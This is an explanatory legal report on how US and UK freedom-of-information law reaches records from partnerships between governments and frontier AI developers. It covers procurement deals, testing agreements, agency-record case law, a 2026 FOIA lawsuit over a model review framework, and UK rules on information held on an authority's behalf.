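# Transparency Duties for AI Developers in Partnership with Governments: How Freedom-of-Information and Public-Function Law Applies

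## How governments and AI developers work together, and how information laws operate

A freedom-of-information (FOI) law lets anyone request information that public bodies hold, subject to a list of exemptions. The US federal government has had such a law since 1966, and the United Kingdom passed one in 2000. Both are called the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but US FOIA and UK FOIA differ in ways that matter for companies. Each law covers public authorities (called "agencies" in US federal law), such as departments, regulators and the armed forces. Private companies are normally not covered, so someone who requests a company's files has no legal right to an answer.

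Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now work extensively with governments. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI build prototypes for the US military. Several of them let government testers try models before release, and three have signed memoranda with the British government. This work generates contracts, test results, emails, briefing slides and logs of what officials typed into a chatbot. The public's chance of seeing any of this material depends heavily on whether it is held by a ministry or the company.

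One reason to want access to this information is concern about power. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will first run inside the companies that develop them, where a company could accumulate power without anyone outside detecting it. They propose that companies share safety information with selected staff and government agencies, which leaves the public trusting the government to use it well. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy argues against that trust because the administration has already retaliated against AI companies over the limits they set on use of their technology. Military work is another reason. Vivian Dong, whose organisation helped a news outlet sue for the Pentagon's AI contracts, says in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon,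 Contracts Reveal* that the public should know "how and under what constraints" the department uses these systems.

### The forms a partnership takes

The simplest arrangement is a purchase. France's Ministry for the Armed Forces awarded the French developer Mistral AI a framework agreement on 16 December 2025, which according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack* gives the armed forces and affiliated public bodies the use of its generative AI tools. In an ordinary contract like this one, the developer has usually created the model, its documentation and its test results before the sale, and it keeps them. The ministry writes and keeps the tender papers and the assessment of bids, and it also keeps the contract. It is less clear who holds officials' prompts and the tool's responses. These are records of government work, but they are stored wherever the software runs, which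 may be on the ministry's own servers or in a vendor's cloud. There can be many such records. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear deterrence, would give more than 10,000 staff access to Anthropic's Claude models.

The US military often prefers to use other transaction agreements, which are contract-like deals, often for prototypes, made outside the ordinary procurement rules. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Under its two-year agreement, Anthropic builds prototypes, fine-tunes them on Defense Department data, and exchanges performance data and operational feedback with the department. Records therefore move in both directions. Company engineers work with military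 data and write the prototype code, while the Pentagon keeps the agreement, the deliverables and any information the company gives it.

Public databases give only limited information about such deals. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards, lists OpenAI's agreement with a potential value of $1,999,999, but the same page reproduces a Pentagon announcement that puts it at $200 million. The deals also change after they are signed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reported on 28 February that OpenAI would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network, and the amended contract that The Intercept later obtained is dated 27 February.

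Testing agreements work differently because the government writes many of the records. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a unit of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The developer gives CAISI access to a model before release, frequently a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's evaluators then test it, in classified settings where necessary, and staff from other agencies may join them. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The test results are therefore government documents from the start, though several agencies may hold them. The developer keeps its training records, its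 own internal tests and its discussion of what CAISI found. Anthropic and OpenAI have had similar arrangements since 2024, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described these as continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. Labels such as "agreement" and "memorandum of understanding" are used loosely, so a document's name is a poor guide to what it requires.

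A memorandum of understanding states what two parties intend to do, usually without binding them. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has three with frontier AI developers. The first was DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), dated 13 February. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information. The most detailed is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from December. It lasts 36 months, creates no financial commitments, and promises DSIT's testing body, the AI Security Institute, priority access to the company's frontier models.

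The government buys nothing under a memorandum, so there are no deliverables. The records are mostly correspondence, meeting notes and technical exchanges, and each side keeps its own. Joint research is the exception, because a draft that two teams write together may well exist in both sets of files. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a second memorandum, for research, that provides for shared access to data and joint publications.

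Grants pay for work that the recipient broadly wants to do anyway. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) said it would put $75 million, alongside $77 million from the chipmaker NVIDIA, into a project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) to build fully open models for scientists. NSF's award record, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, classes the award as a cooperative agreement, which is similar to a grant except that the agency stays involved in the work. The record gives an end date of July 2030. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes a similar European Union competition, which offers funding to a single project to train a frontier model.

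Ai2 creates and keeps nearly all of its project's records. For US awards, eCFR's *Restrictions on public access to records* provides that FOIA does not apply to records that remain under the recipient's control, with an exception set out in a neighbouring section. Records that the recipient gives to the agency generally do fall under FOIA. Agencies may not forbid recipients to open their files, except where the material is sensitive, but the rule does not require recipients to open them. Ai2 intends to publish its models because openness is the purpose of the project, so people should not need an FOI law to get them. FOIA would not cover its internal emails about the project while they remain under Ai2's control, unless the exception applies.

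A government can also buy part of a developer. On 16 April 2026 the UK announced the first companies to receive backing from its £500 million Sovereign AI programme, which combines equity investment with other support, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*. There is also a proposal for the US government to take a stake in OpenAI, a frontier developer. A government that buys shares receives accounts, notices and anything else its investment agreement entitles it to, and it writes its own papers on why it invested, but the company's working files stay with the company.

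In a joint venture, the partners set up a new company, which creates most of the records. École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025) announced one on 19 May for a large AI computing campus near Paris. Bpifrance is the French national investment bank, MGX is an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral AI and NVIDIA are private companies. If the venture sends its shareholders a construction plan, all four will hold copies under very different rules, and a requester's chances of getting the plan will depend on whose copy they ask for.

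### One request, from letter to lawsuit

In the summer of 2026 the US government was building a system for reviewing frontier models before release. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary review framework within 60 days. It also called for a clearinghouse where government and industry would handle cybersecurity vulnerabilities together, which launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. On 3 August the White House told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to disclose its contents or which companies had agreed to it. Four days later Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, requested the framework. The case is useful to follow because the organisation has published its papers and the request went through almost every stage that a request can.

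Anyone may request records under US FOIA. *Hot Topics in Federal FOIA* (McCraw and Townsend, 2023) explains that a requester need only send the agency a written request that "reasonably describes" the records. The letters in Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) sought the text of the framework, records identifying the companies that had joined or been invited, the legal authority behind it, and the corresponding records for GOLD EAGLE. They also asked for a fee waiver and for expedited processing, which US FOIA offers to people whose main activity is disseminating information and who can show an urgent need to inform the public.

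The letters went to four agencies: the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the Treasury, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. None went to an AI company, because a letter to OpenAI would have had no legal force. US FOIA defines an agency as a department or other establishment of the executive branch, including a "Government controlled corporation". The definition excludes the President's immediate personal staff, so some White House offices must answer requests and others need not.

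The agency must then search, but only for agency records. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. The agency does not have to create new records to answer a request. McCraw and Townsend describe a 2023 case that softened this rule a little. A federal appeals court held that the immigration enforcement agency could replace people's identity numbers with anonymous codes, and that doing so did not count as creating a record. Under UK FOIA, the test is instead whether the authority "holds" the information, including information that someone else holds on its behalf.

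US agencies have 20 working days to decide on an ordinary request and ten calendar days to decide whether to expedite it. El-Mallawany (2026), the lawyer who sent requests to four offices, described to the court how they handled them in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*. On day ten, the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", and did not rule on expedited processing or fees. The science office said it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked her to paste the text into an email. By 1 September, the other two had not acknowledged her requests.

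McCraw and Townsend say that agencies rarely meet the deadlines for answering information requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* notes that the federal backlog reached a record in fiscal year 2025, when a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average.

A requester who is refused has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency and must do so before suing, but one who gets no decision in time can go straight to court. El-Mallawany treated the cyber director's reply as a refusal to expedite and appealed the next day, without result. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before the full case is heard. The ordinary 20 working days had not yet run out, so she relied on the ten-day limit in her declaration. She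 also said the matter was urgent because part of the law that appeared to underpin GOLD EAGLE was due to expire on 30 September, and Congress would be debating its renewal without knowing how the government was using it.

Two weeks later the parties agreed to narrow the request to four categories, including the framework itself. The government answered on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presents this as a refusal despite the September agreement. The government's letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it, named after a 1973 court case.

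US FOIA has nine exemptions, and an agency that withholds records must show that one applies. It must still release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. A 2016 amendment also requires the agency to reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that, to withhold internal deliberations, an agency must explain concretely how disclosure "would", not merely "could", damage them. In some cases an agency may refuse even to confirm whether records exist, which is known as a Glomar response.

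The government claimed three exemptions for the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers material that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects, among other things, deliberations that come before a decision. At least two of these claims look open to challenge. El-Mallawany's declaration says that the White House reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified, so Exemption 1 would be hard to apply unless somebody classified it later. Exemption 5 also seems a poor fit because the framework is a finished text that companies are supposed to follow. Still, Exemption 3 could be enough on its own if the statute fits, because the government needs only one valid exemption for each passage.

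If the parties do not settle, a judge decides whether the exemptions hold, and the losing side can appeal. In Britain, a requester complains to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, before the case reaches the courts, and either side can appeal the Commissioner's decision to a tribunal.

### Two duties, and four ways into a company

Some US states and the European Union now also require AI developers themselves to publish information. This duty applies without anyone asking and covers only what the legislature listed, such as a safety policy or a summary of risk tests, whereas a public authority's duty to answer requests begins when somebody asks and covers any existing record that isn't exempt. A developer could publish everything the law requires of it and still reveal nothing about its dealings with a ministry. But when a law or an agreement makes a developer report to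 an agency, the report becomes a document in the agency's files, and a requester can ask for it there.

By default, only the public authority has a duty to answer information requests, but that duty can extend to a company in four ways.

Freedom-of-information (FOI) law can reach particular records held by a company without covering the company itself. It treats a file in the company's hands as if it belonged to the authority when the authority controls it (the US approach) or when the company holds it on the authority's behalf (the British approach). The request goes to the authority, which has to retrieve the file. Military data that a developer holds for fine-tuning a prototype is an obvious candidate for this treatment, and the developer's own research notes are a much weaker one.

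Some laws also place public duties on private bodies whose work is public enough. Such a law would more easily cover a developer that ran a benefits office than one that sold the office its software.

Ownership matters where the law covers bodies that the state owns or controls, as the US definition of an agency does with government-controlled corporations. Whether a company is covered then depends on the size and terms of the state's holding, and a small stake bought through an investment programme may not be enough. Being covered has much wider consequences, though, because a company that counts as a public authority may have to answer requests for its files in general, including those unrelated to any government project.

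Finally, a statute, or an order made under one, can impose the duty on a named company or class of companies, and a contract can require a developer to hand over records when the authority receives a request. Both depend on the legislature or the parties having thought of it in advance. None of the three British memoranda has a clause on FOI requests, and the government could not have enforced one because all three are expressly not legally binding.

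## When a contractor's files count as agency records in US federal law

A company's files, however important, are open to requests under US FOIA only if the government partner is an agency and the files pass the *Tax Analysts* test for agency records. The agency has to prove that a document is not an agency record, but it knows what the documents are and how its contractor keeps them, while the requester usually does not.

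### Whether the government partner is an agency

Most government bodies that partner with AI developers, such as the Defense Department and NIST, are clearly agencies. It is less clear whether commissions, task forces and White House offices are, and much AI policy now comes from bodies like these.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to review advances in AI and recommend action to the President and Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the commission for its records in September 2019. According to EPIC, the commission had by then held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing agendas or minutes. The government argued that the commission only gave advice and so was not an agency. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial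 Intelligence* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed, because US FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch" and Congress had used almost the same words when it created the commission. Judge Trevor McFadden also noted that the same Act created a commission on cyberspace and expressly exempted it from US FOIA, so Congress evidently knew how to write an exemption and had not written one for the AI commission. Six months later, McFadden ruled that the commission must also open its meetings, under a separate law on advisory committees, as Law & Crime's *Federal Judge Orders National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to Open Meetings* reported.

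Courts treat offices inside the Executive Office of the President differently. A 1974 congressional report did not count the President's personal staff as an agency, nor any unit whose only function is to advise and assist the President, and courts have followed it. The distinction comes from *Soucie v. David* (1971), in which the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) held that a White House science office was an agency because it evaluated federal programmes as well as giving advice. CREW's *Brief in Opposition for Respondent Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington* (2026) sets out the current test, which dates from *Meyer v. Bush* (1993). Courts look at how closely the unit works with the President, what power the President has delegated to it, and whether it has a self-contained structure.

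CREW, a watchdog group, filed that brief in a case about the US DOGE Service, the cost-cutting unit that President Trump set up in the Executive Office in January 2025. CREW had asked the unit for organisational charts, financial disclosures and other records, and the unit had refused, saying it was not an agency. In March 2025 Judge Christopher Cooper ruled that it probably was. FedScoop's *Supreme Court to decide if DOGE records will stay hidden* (2026) gives his three reasons: executive orders seemed to give the unit substantial authority of its own, Trump and Elon Musk had spoken as though it had such authority, and it had exercised power over much of the government. The government then produced a declaration that the unit only advised. Cooper ordered discovery, a compulsory exchange of documents and testimony, to find out whether that was true.

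In *U.S. Doge Service v. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court found part of that order too broad. The Court objected to the demand for the unit's recommendations to the rest of the executive branch and for evidence of whether anyone followed them, because agency status "cannot turn on the entity's ability to persuade". CREW dropped those demands, and the D.C. Circuit let the rest stand. The government appealed again, and on 13 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. FedScoop expects a ruling next summer, and discovery is on hold until then.

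The justices may not decide whether the DOGE Service is an agency. According to SCOTUSblog's *U.S. Doge Service v. U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia* (2026), the government's petition is about whether the D.C. Circuit followed the earlier order and whether courts may order broad discovery to settle an advisory body's status. A ruling for the government would still make it harder to show that FOIA covers White House units, because the order that creates a unit may reveal little about the power it actually uses, and without discovery a requester would have to prove that power from public documents.

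The same uncertainty applies to the newest AI body, a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It will coordinate federal work on AI, consult AI companies and others, and report to the President and the chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary.

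No court has ruled on whether the task force is an agency. On the announced facts it probably isn't, since it answers directly to the President, its members have other jobs, and its coordinating role is close to advising. In *Meyer v. Bush*, the D.C. Circuit held that a Reagan-era task force of senior officials, chaired by the Vice President, was not an agency. The answer might change if the new task force gained its own staff and the power to make decisions, such as which models a company may release.

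A requester can avoid the problem by writing to the members' home departments, most of which are agencies. But in 2013 the D.C. Circuit refused to let a requester reconstruct the President's appointments from the Secret Service's visitor logs, because the President's own calendar is outside US FOIA. Emails between an AI company and Treasury staff have much less to do with the President's calendar, so a request to Treasury for them has a fair chance.

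### Records the agency created or obtained

The leading case about files in private hands concerns diabetes research. In 1959 a group of doctors and scientists formed the University Group Diabetes Program, which compared five treatments in more than 1,000 patients at 12 clinics. Federal grants of about $15 million paid for the whole study. In 1970 the group reported that tolbutamide, a diabetes pill, raised the risk of death from cardiovascular disease. An association of specialists who disputed this asked for the raw data, more than 55 million records. When the group refused, the association made a US FOIA request to the federal health department, whose diabetes institute had awarded the grants.

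The government was heavily involved with these data. The institute supervised the grant and had the right to inspect the records or take permanent custody of them, though it never used that right. It hired another private body to check the study, and that body looked at some raw data but passed none on. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on the study when it proposed warning labels for this type of pill. During a later audit, the FDA copied a small sample of the raw data, and that sample became available to the critics.

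In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the rest of the data were not agency records. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Congress had left grant recipients out of the definition of an agency, so funding and supervision that didn't make a recipient an agency couldn't make its records agency records either. A grant recipient becomes part of the government only under something close to day-to-day supervision. The government's unused right of access to the data was not enough, because US FOIA covers records that an agency has "in fact obtained", not those it could have obtained. The government has a right to inspect enormous numbers of private documents, including those of taxpayers and employers, and the diabetes institute alone had some 18,000 grants outstanding. Making an agency exercise such a right would be like making it create a record, which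 US FOIA doesn't require. The FDA's reliance on the study was irrelevant unless an agency had first created or obtained the data.

This is probably the most important ruling in the field for AI developers. A testing agreement may entitle CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to see everything a developer knows about a model's dangers. But documents that CAISI never collects remain the developer's own, even if the government bases its decisions on a summary of them.

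In its ruling, the Court expressly declined to define what an agency must do to "obtain" a document, beyond holding that an unused right of access isn't enough. Rehnquist also relied on the money being a grant. Congress requires agencies to use a procurement contract when they acquire goods or services for the government's own use, and the dissent suggested that data bought under such a contract might be treated differently. The Pentagon's prototype deals with AI developers are neither grants nor ordinary procurement contracts, so each side could argue that the distinction helps it.

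Justice William Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall, dissented. He would have weighed how much a record matters to understanding the government's actions against how closely the agency is tied to the record. That tie would depend on who prompted, paid for and supervised the record's creation, and how much control the government kept. Under this approach, the diabetes data were agency records. The government had paid for everything, could take the data whenever it liked and had acted on the conclusions, which nobody could assess without the data. Brennan accepted that many grant recipients' files should stay closed. But he expected agencies to rely increasingly on outside organisations, and he feared that secrecy would return if the public could not obtain their records.

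Rehnquist's rule is easier to apply, and it protects researchers from having to open their files simply because the government paid for them. Its weakness is that an agency can limit what the public may request by choosing what to collect. Congress later changed the result for some research grants, but the rule still stands.

### Records the agency controls

Nine years later, the Supreme Court's *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* dealt with documents that an agency did have. It required the Justice Department to give a publisher of tax news the court decisions that the department had received while litigating tax cases, even though judges had written them and they were available from the courts. The Court held that an agency controls a document that came into its possession in the legitimate conduct of its official duties, whatever the author intended. A developer therefore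 cannot keep a report from becoming an agency record by stamping it "company property" before sending it to CAISI.

Read literally, that definition leaves out any document that the agency has never possessed. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless found room for some in *Burka v. HHS* (1996). The case was about data on teenagers' smoking habits, held by a contractor of the health department. As Hammitt (2013), in *Case Hopes to Expand What is Available under FOIA*, explains, the court treated the data as an agency record because the department had closely supervised their collection and use, and had relied on them in making policy. Lawyers call this "constructive control". To judge whether it exists, courts use four control factors, which Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Records Subject to FOIA* lists:

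1. whether the document's creator intended to keep control of it or give it up;
2. whether the agency can use and dispose of it as it sees fit;
3. how far agency staff have read it or relied on it;
4. how far the agency has integrated it into its own record system or files.

Other courts have built on *Burka*. One held that a contractor's re-analysis of a breast cancer study, done with methods that the agency prescribed, was an agency record. In 2008, another reached the same result for a contractor's records of its care for chimpanzees owned by the National Institutes of Health. The agency also owned the building, required the contractor to keep the records and could inspect them. These cases are the best precedents for someone seeking records of an AI prototype that a developer has built to military instructions with military data.

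Actual use seems to matter most among the factors. In 2008 a federal regulator became conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and gained legal title to their records. The D.C. Circuit held in 2011 that owning records is not the same as controlling them. Two factors favoured the requester, but nobody at the regulator had used the documents, which the court called "fatal". In a later case, the D.C. Circuit (2021) upheld a ruling that officials' web browsing histories were not agency records, even though the trial judge had found that three of the four factors pointed towards control. A contract that gives the government ownership of a developer's test data may therefore do little to make the data agency records unless officials also read it.

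The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and five nearby states, was stricter still in *Rocky Mountain Wild, Inc. v. United States Forest Service* (2018). A private venture wanted to swap land with the Forest Service, which first needed a study of the environmental effects. Under a memorandum of understanding, the venture hired a consultancy to write the study under Forest Service supervision. A conservation group requested the records, and the dispute was over documents that the consultancy and its 13 subcontractors had never shared with the agency. The consultancy's employment agreement seemed to help the group, because it described the work product as belonging to the Forest Service and required the consultancy to hand over any information the agency requested if someone challenged the project in court.

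The Tenth Circuit rejected each of the group's arguments. The agency had not created the documents, because supervising through briefings and task lists fell short of day-to-day control. It had not obtained them either, because it had never seen them, and its right to ask for them made no difference, as in *Forsham*. The court also rejected the reasoning of *Gilmore v. Department of Energy* (1998), an earlier California ruling that treated contractual ownership as enough to make a contractor's documents agency records. It declined to apply the control factors and did not decide whether constructive control is compatible with Supreme Court precedent. It distinguished *Burka* because the agency there planned to collect the data and had not really contested the point.

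The trial judge in *Rocky Mountain Wild* worried that an agency could keep records out of reach of the Freedom of Information Act by delegating a task, inspecting the work at the contractor's office without taking anything away, and telling the contractor to send only selected parts. The Tenth Circuit said this hadn't happened, and that people could instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts review an agency's decision using all the material the agency directly or indirectly considered. The conservation group had won such a case. That remedy is much weaker for AI testing, because it requires an agency decision to challenge, and a voluntary evaluation of a model may not lead to one.

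Courts elsewhere are also divided. According to the Reporters Committee, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, declined in 2019 to adopt the control factors because they fit poorly with Supreme Court precedent. It instead considers a range of evidence on whether an agency possesses the records in connection with its business. The D.C. Circuit has itself acknowledged that *Burka* took its list of factors from a vacated opinion. But US FOIA lets anyone sue in Washington, where courts still use the factors, so requesters have some choice over which law applies.

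The most recent example is *Center for Biological Diversity v. Forest Service*, a case about another land exchange, this time with a mining company, which the federal district court in Washington decided in March 2025. Blutstein (2025), in *Court opinion issued Mar. 28, 2025*, reports that the judge applied the control factors and found that the contractor's appraisal of the land was an agency record, because the Forest Service constructively controlled it, but that the documents containing the underlying data were not. This fits the earlier cases, since an agency commissions an appraisal in order to rely on it and often has no reason to read the contractor's workings. It also leaves the public with a conclusion it cannot check, as Brennan feared. The appraisal itself might still be withheld, because the court accepted that it was part of the agency's internal deliberations, although the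 court rejected the agency's account of the harm that disclosure would cause.

### Contractors who store an agency's records

In 2007 Congress amended the definition of a record to include information that a company under government contract maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". Courts have read this narrowly, so the amendment does not cover a contractor's files merely because the contractor keeps records of its work. It stops an agency from escaping US FOIA by having a contractor store its files, and it covers little else. In *Rocky Mountain Wild*, a conservation group argued that the amendment covered a consultancy's documents because the consultancy had to index them in a system that the Forest Service prescribed. The Tenth Circuit disagreed, holding that the consultancy's job was to write a study and that keeping its notes in order did not make it a records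 manager. The Justice Department had told Congress that it would have serious concerns if the amendment were meant to overrule *Forsham* and *Tax Analysts*.

In the closest case to a modern software service, a group of small businesses asked the Small Business Administration for a former employee's mobile phone records, which Verizon held. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the group in 2010. According to a Department of Justice digest of the case, the court found that the agency had no duty to keep the records, or to look for them once it no longer had them.

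An official's conversations with a chatbot raise the same problem, because the vendor may hold the only copy. If the agency's contract requires the vendor to archive the conversations on its behalf, the 2007 amendment should apply. If the vendor keeps them only for billing or security, they look more like Verizon's records. But it is easier to argue that the agency created these records, because the official wrote one side of each conversation in the course of government work.

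A D.C. Circuit ruling (2016) supports this argument. The director of the White House science office had used a private email account for official business. The government relied on the established rule that courts cannot order an agency to acquire records it does not have. The court accepted the rule but let the case continue, reasoning that an agency head's work emails do not fall outside US FOIA merely because they are in a private account.

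### Models and their weights

A requester might also want the model itself, for instance to study the version the government tested. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces, which are stored as computer files. US FOIA covers information in any format, including electronic formats, so the weights' format does not exclude them. It is less clear whether software counts as a record.

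Two trial courts have reached different results on requests for software. In *Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton v. HHS* (1993), a court in Washington held that certain computer programs were records because they were so closely fitted to a health study's database that their design reflected how the study worked. *Gilmore*, the California case on ownership, concerned videoconferencing software that a privately run laboratory had developed. The court refused the request partly because the software revealed nothing about the Energy Department's structure or decisions.

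If courts follow both rulings, a lot depends on how far the agency shaped the model. A general-purpose model is the same for every customer, so its weights resemble the videoconferencing software in *Gilmore*. A version fine-tuned on Defense Department data is closer to the programs in *Cleary*, because the changes to its weights come from the department's data and its choices about what the model should do. But *Gilmore* may be wrong on this point. The court decisions requested in *Tax Analysts* also revealed little about how the Justice Department worked, but they were agency records.

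A request for model weights will usually fail earlier, because most agencies use a model over a network connection and never receive a copy. Even when a copy runs on government computers, the developer's licence may restrict what the agency can do with it, which counts against agency control. A request that got past these problems would still face the exemption for trade secrets.

Requesters also cannot get the model's answers by asking an agency to put questions to it, because US FOIA does not require agencies to create records. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that an agency does not create a new record when it searches a database and extracts data already there. But a model's reply to a new prompt does not exist until the model generates it, so the agency would have to create a record.

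### A safety evaluation as an example

Suppose a developer signs a testing agreement with CAISI. The developer runs its own safety tests before releasing a new model and sends CAISI a report on the results. The raw test transcripts stay on the developer's servers, though the agreement allows CAISI to inspect them. CAISI's staff also get two weeks' access to the model through the developer's website, where they type in prompts and read the replies. A journalist then requests all of this material under FOIA.

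The report is an agency record under *Tax Analysts* because CAISI obtained it in the course of its official duties and has it when the request arrives. CAISI may still be able to withhold it under an exemption. The developer's earlier drafts are not agency records if CAISI never received them.

The transcripts of the developer's own tests are probably out of reach. Under *Forsham*, CAISI's right to inspect them does not make them agency records, and the 2025 land appraisal case suggests that a report can be an agency record while the data behind it are not. The journalist's chances would improve in the D.C. Circuit if CAISI had designed the tests, supervised the staff who ran them and planned to collect the transcripts, because those facts would resemble *Burka*. In the Tenth Circuit, these facts might not be enough unless CAISI had received the files.

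The outcome is less clear if CAISI's staff read the transcripts on the developer's screens and take no copies. This is very close to the blind spot that the trial judge described in *Rocky Mountain Wild*. The staff have used their right of access, so *Forsham* does not settle the matter, and they have read the documents, which supports agency control on one factor. But the agency has not filed the transcripts and cannot dispose of them as it likes. A court that requires possession would rule for the government, while one that applies the control factors could rule for either side.

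Any notes, screenshots or scores that CAISI staff save on government systems during their two weeks of testing are agency records, because the agency created them and holds them. The log of their prompts and the model's replies may exist only on the developer's servers. The journalist has a better argument for obtaining this log than for the developer's own tests, since government employees wrote the prompts and used the replies for government work. The 2016 email ruling supports that argument, but the phone records case weighs against it, particularly if the agreement lets the developer delete the log.

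US FOIA applies to records, and two weeks of access to a model is not itself a record. If the staff saved nothing and the developer deleted its log, the journalist would have no document to obtain, even though the government had learned what the model could do.

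## Information held on an authority's behalf in the UK, Australia and New Zealand

Under UK FOIA, a log stored only on a developer's servers can count as government information even if no official has ever opened it. Under section 3(2), a public authority holds information if it has the information "otherwise than on behalf of another person" or if someone else holds it "on behalf of the authority". Section 3(2)(b), the second condition, covers files that contractors hold for the authority, although requests still go to the authority.

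### What it means to hold information

The leading case is the Upper Tribunal's *University of Newcastle upon Tyne v Information Commissioner and BUAV* (2011). BUAV, which campaigned against animal experiments, asked for the parts of two Home Office licences that described how university scientists experimented on primates. The university replied that it did not hold the licences because individual staff held them under their personal legal duties. The Information Commissioner accepted this, but the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals from the Commissioner, rejected it. The tribunal found that the university's vet kept the licences for the registrar, who represented the governing body, and the Upper Tribunal agreed.

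Judge Wikeley treated "hold" as an ordinary English word and the question as one of fact. He imagined asking a commuter on the Tyne and Wear Metro whether the university had the information, and expected the reply "Of course it has." There must be "an appropriate connection between the information and the authority", whether or not the authority controls, possesses or owns the information. Information that an authority keeps partly for itself and partly for someone else still counts as held by the authority. The university also argued that it couldn't hold the licences because passing on confidential licensing information was a crime, but Wikeley thought secrecy rules were relevant only to the later question of exemptions. By the same reasoning, a confidentiality clause in an AI contract may help a ministry refuse a request, but it should not take the document outside the Act.

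The Court of Appeal approved Wikeley's approach in 2017. In January 2026 the Upper Tribunal examined the words "on behalf of" more closely in *Farfan v ICO and anor* (2026). Jesús Siller Farfán had asked the University of Central Lancashire for its vice-chancellor's correspondence about another university. The emails were on the university's computer systems, but the vice-chancellor had sent and received them as deputy chair of an employers' association. Judge Holly Stout upheld a finding that the university held them solely on the vice-chancellor's behalf in that separate role. Stout thought the university's interest in keeping its systems secure wasn't enough, because every holder of information has such an interest. This reasoning conflicts with two Scottish appeal rulings that had relied on an authority's interest in the information.

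Stout remarks that an authority normally counts as holding data on cloud facilities that it leases, and that when one party acts as another's agent, the information the agent holds counts as the principal's. An AI company acting as a ministry's agent therefore holds its information for the ministry.

### How the contract decides

Few contracts list the information the contractor holds for the authority. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) therefore tells authorities to look for indirect signs in the contract: what the contractor must report, what the authority has a right to see, and who keeps the files when the contract ends.

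In August 2011, Willem Visser asked Southwark Council for the register that schools signed when they arrived at a London leisure centre. Visser had noticed that the centre kept reserving its pool for schools that didn't turn up. The register belonged to Fusion Lifestyle, the company that ran the centre, and the council said Fusion kept it only for its own administration. The contract didn't require Fusion to keep a register or send it to the council.

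The First-tier Tribunal (2013) nevertheless ruled for Visser. The contract required Fusion to attract more young people and to report on school use, and Fusion's fee fell if it missed targets. Fusion's managers compiled their figures from the register, so the tribunal concluded that Fusion held the register for the council's purposes. Fusion also used it to run the site and plan for emergencies, but this didn't change the result. The tribunal ordered disclosure within 30 days, with the signatures removed.

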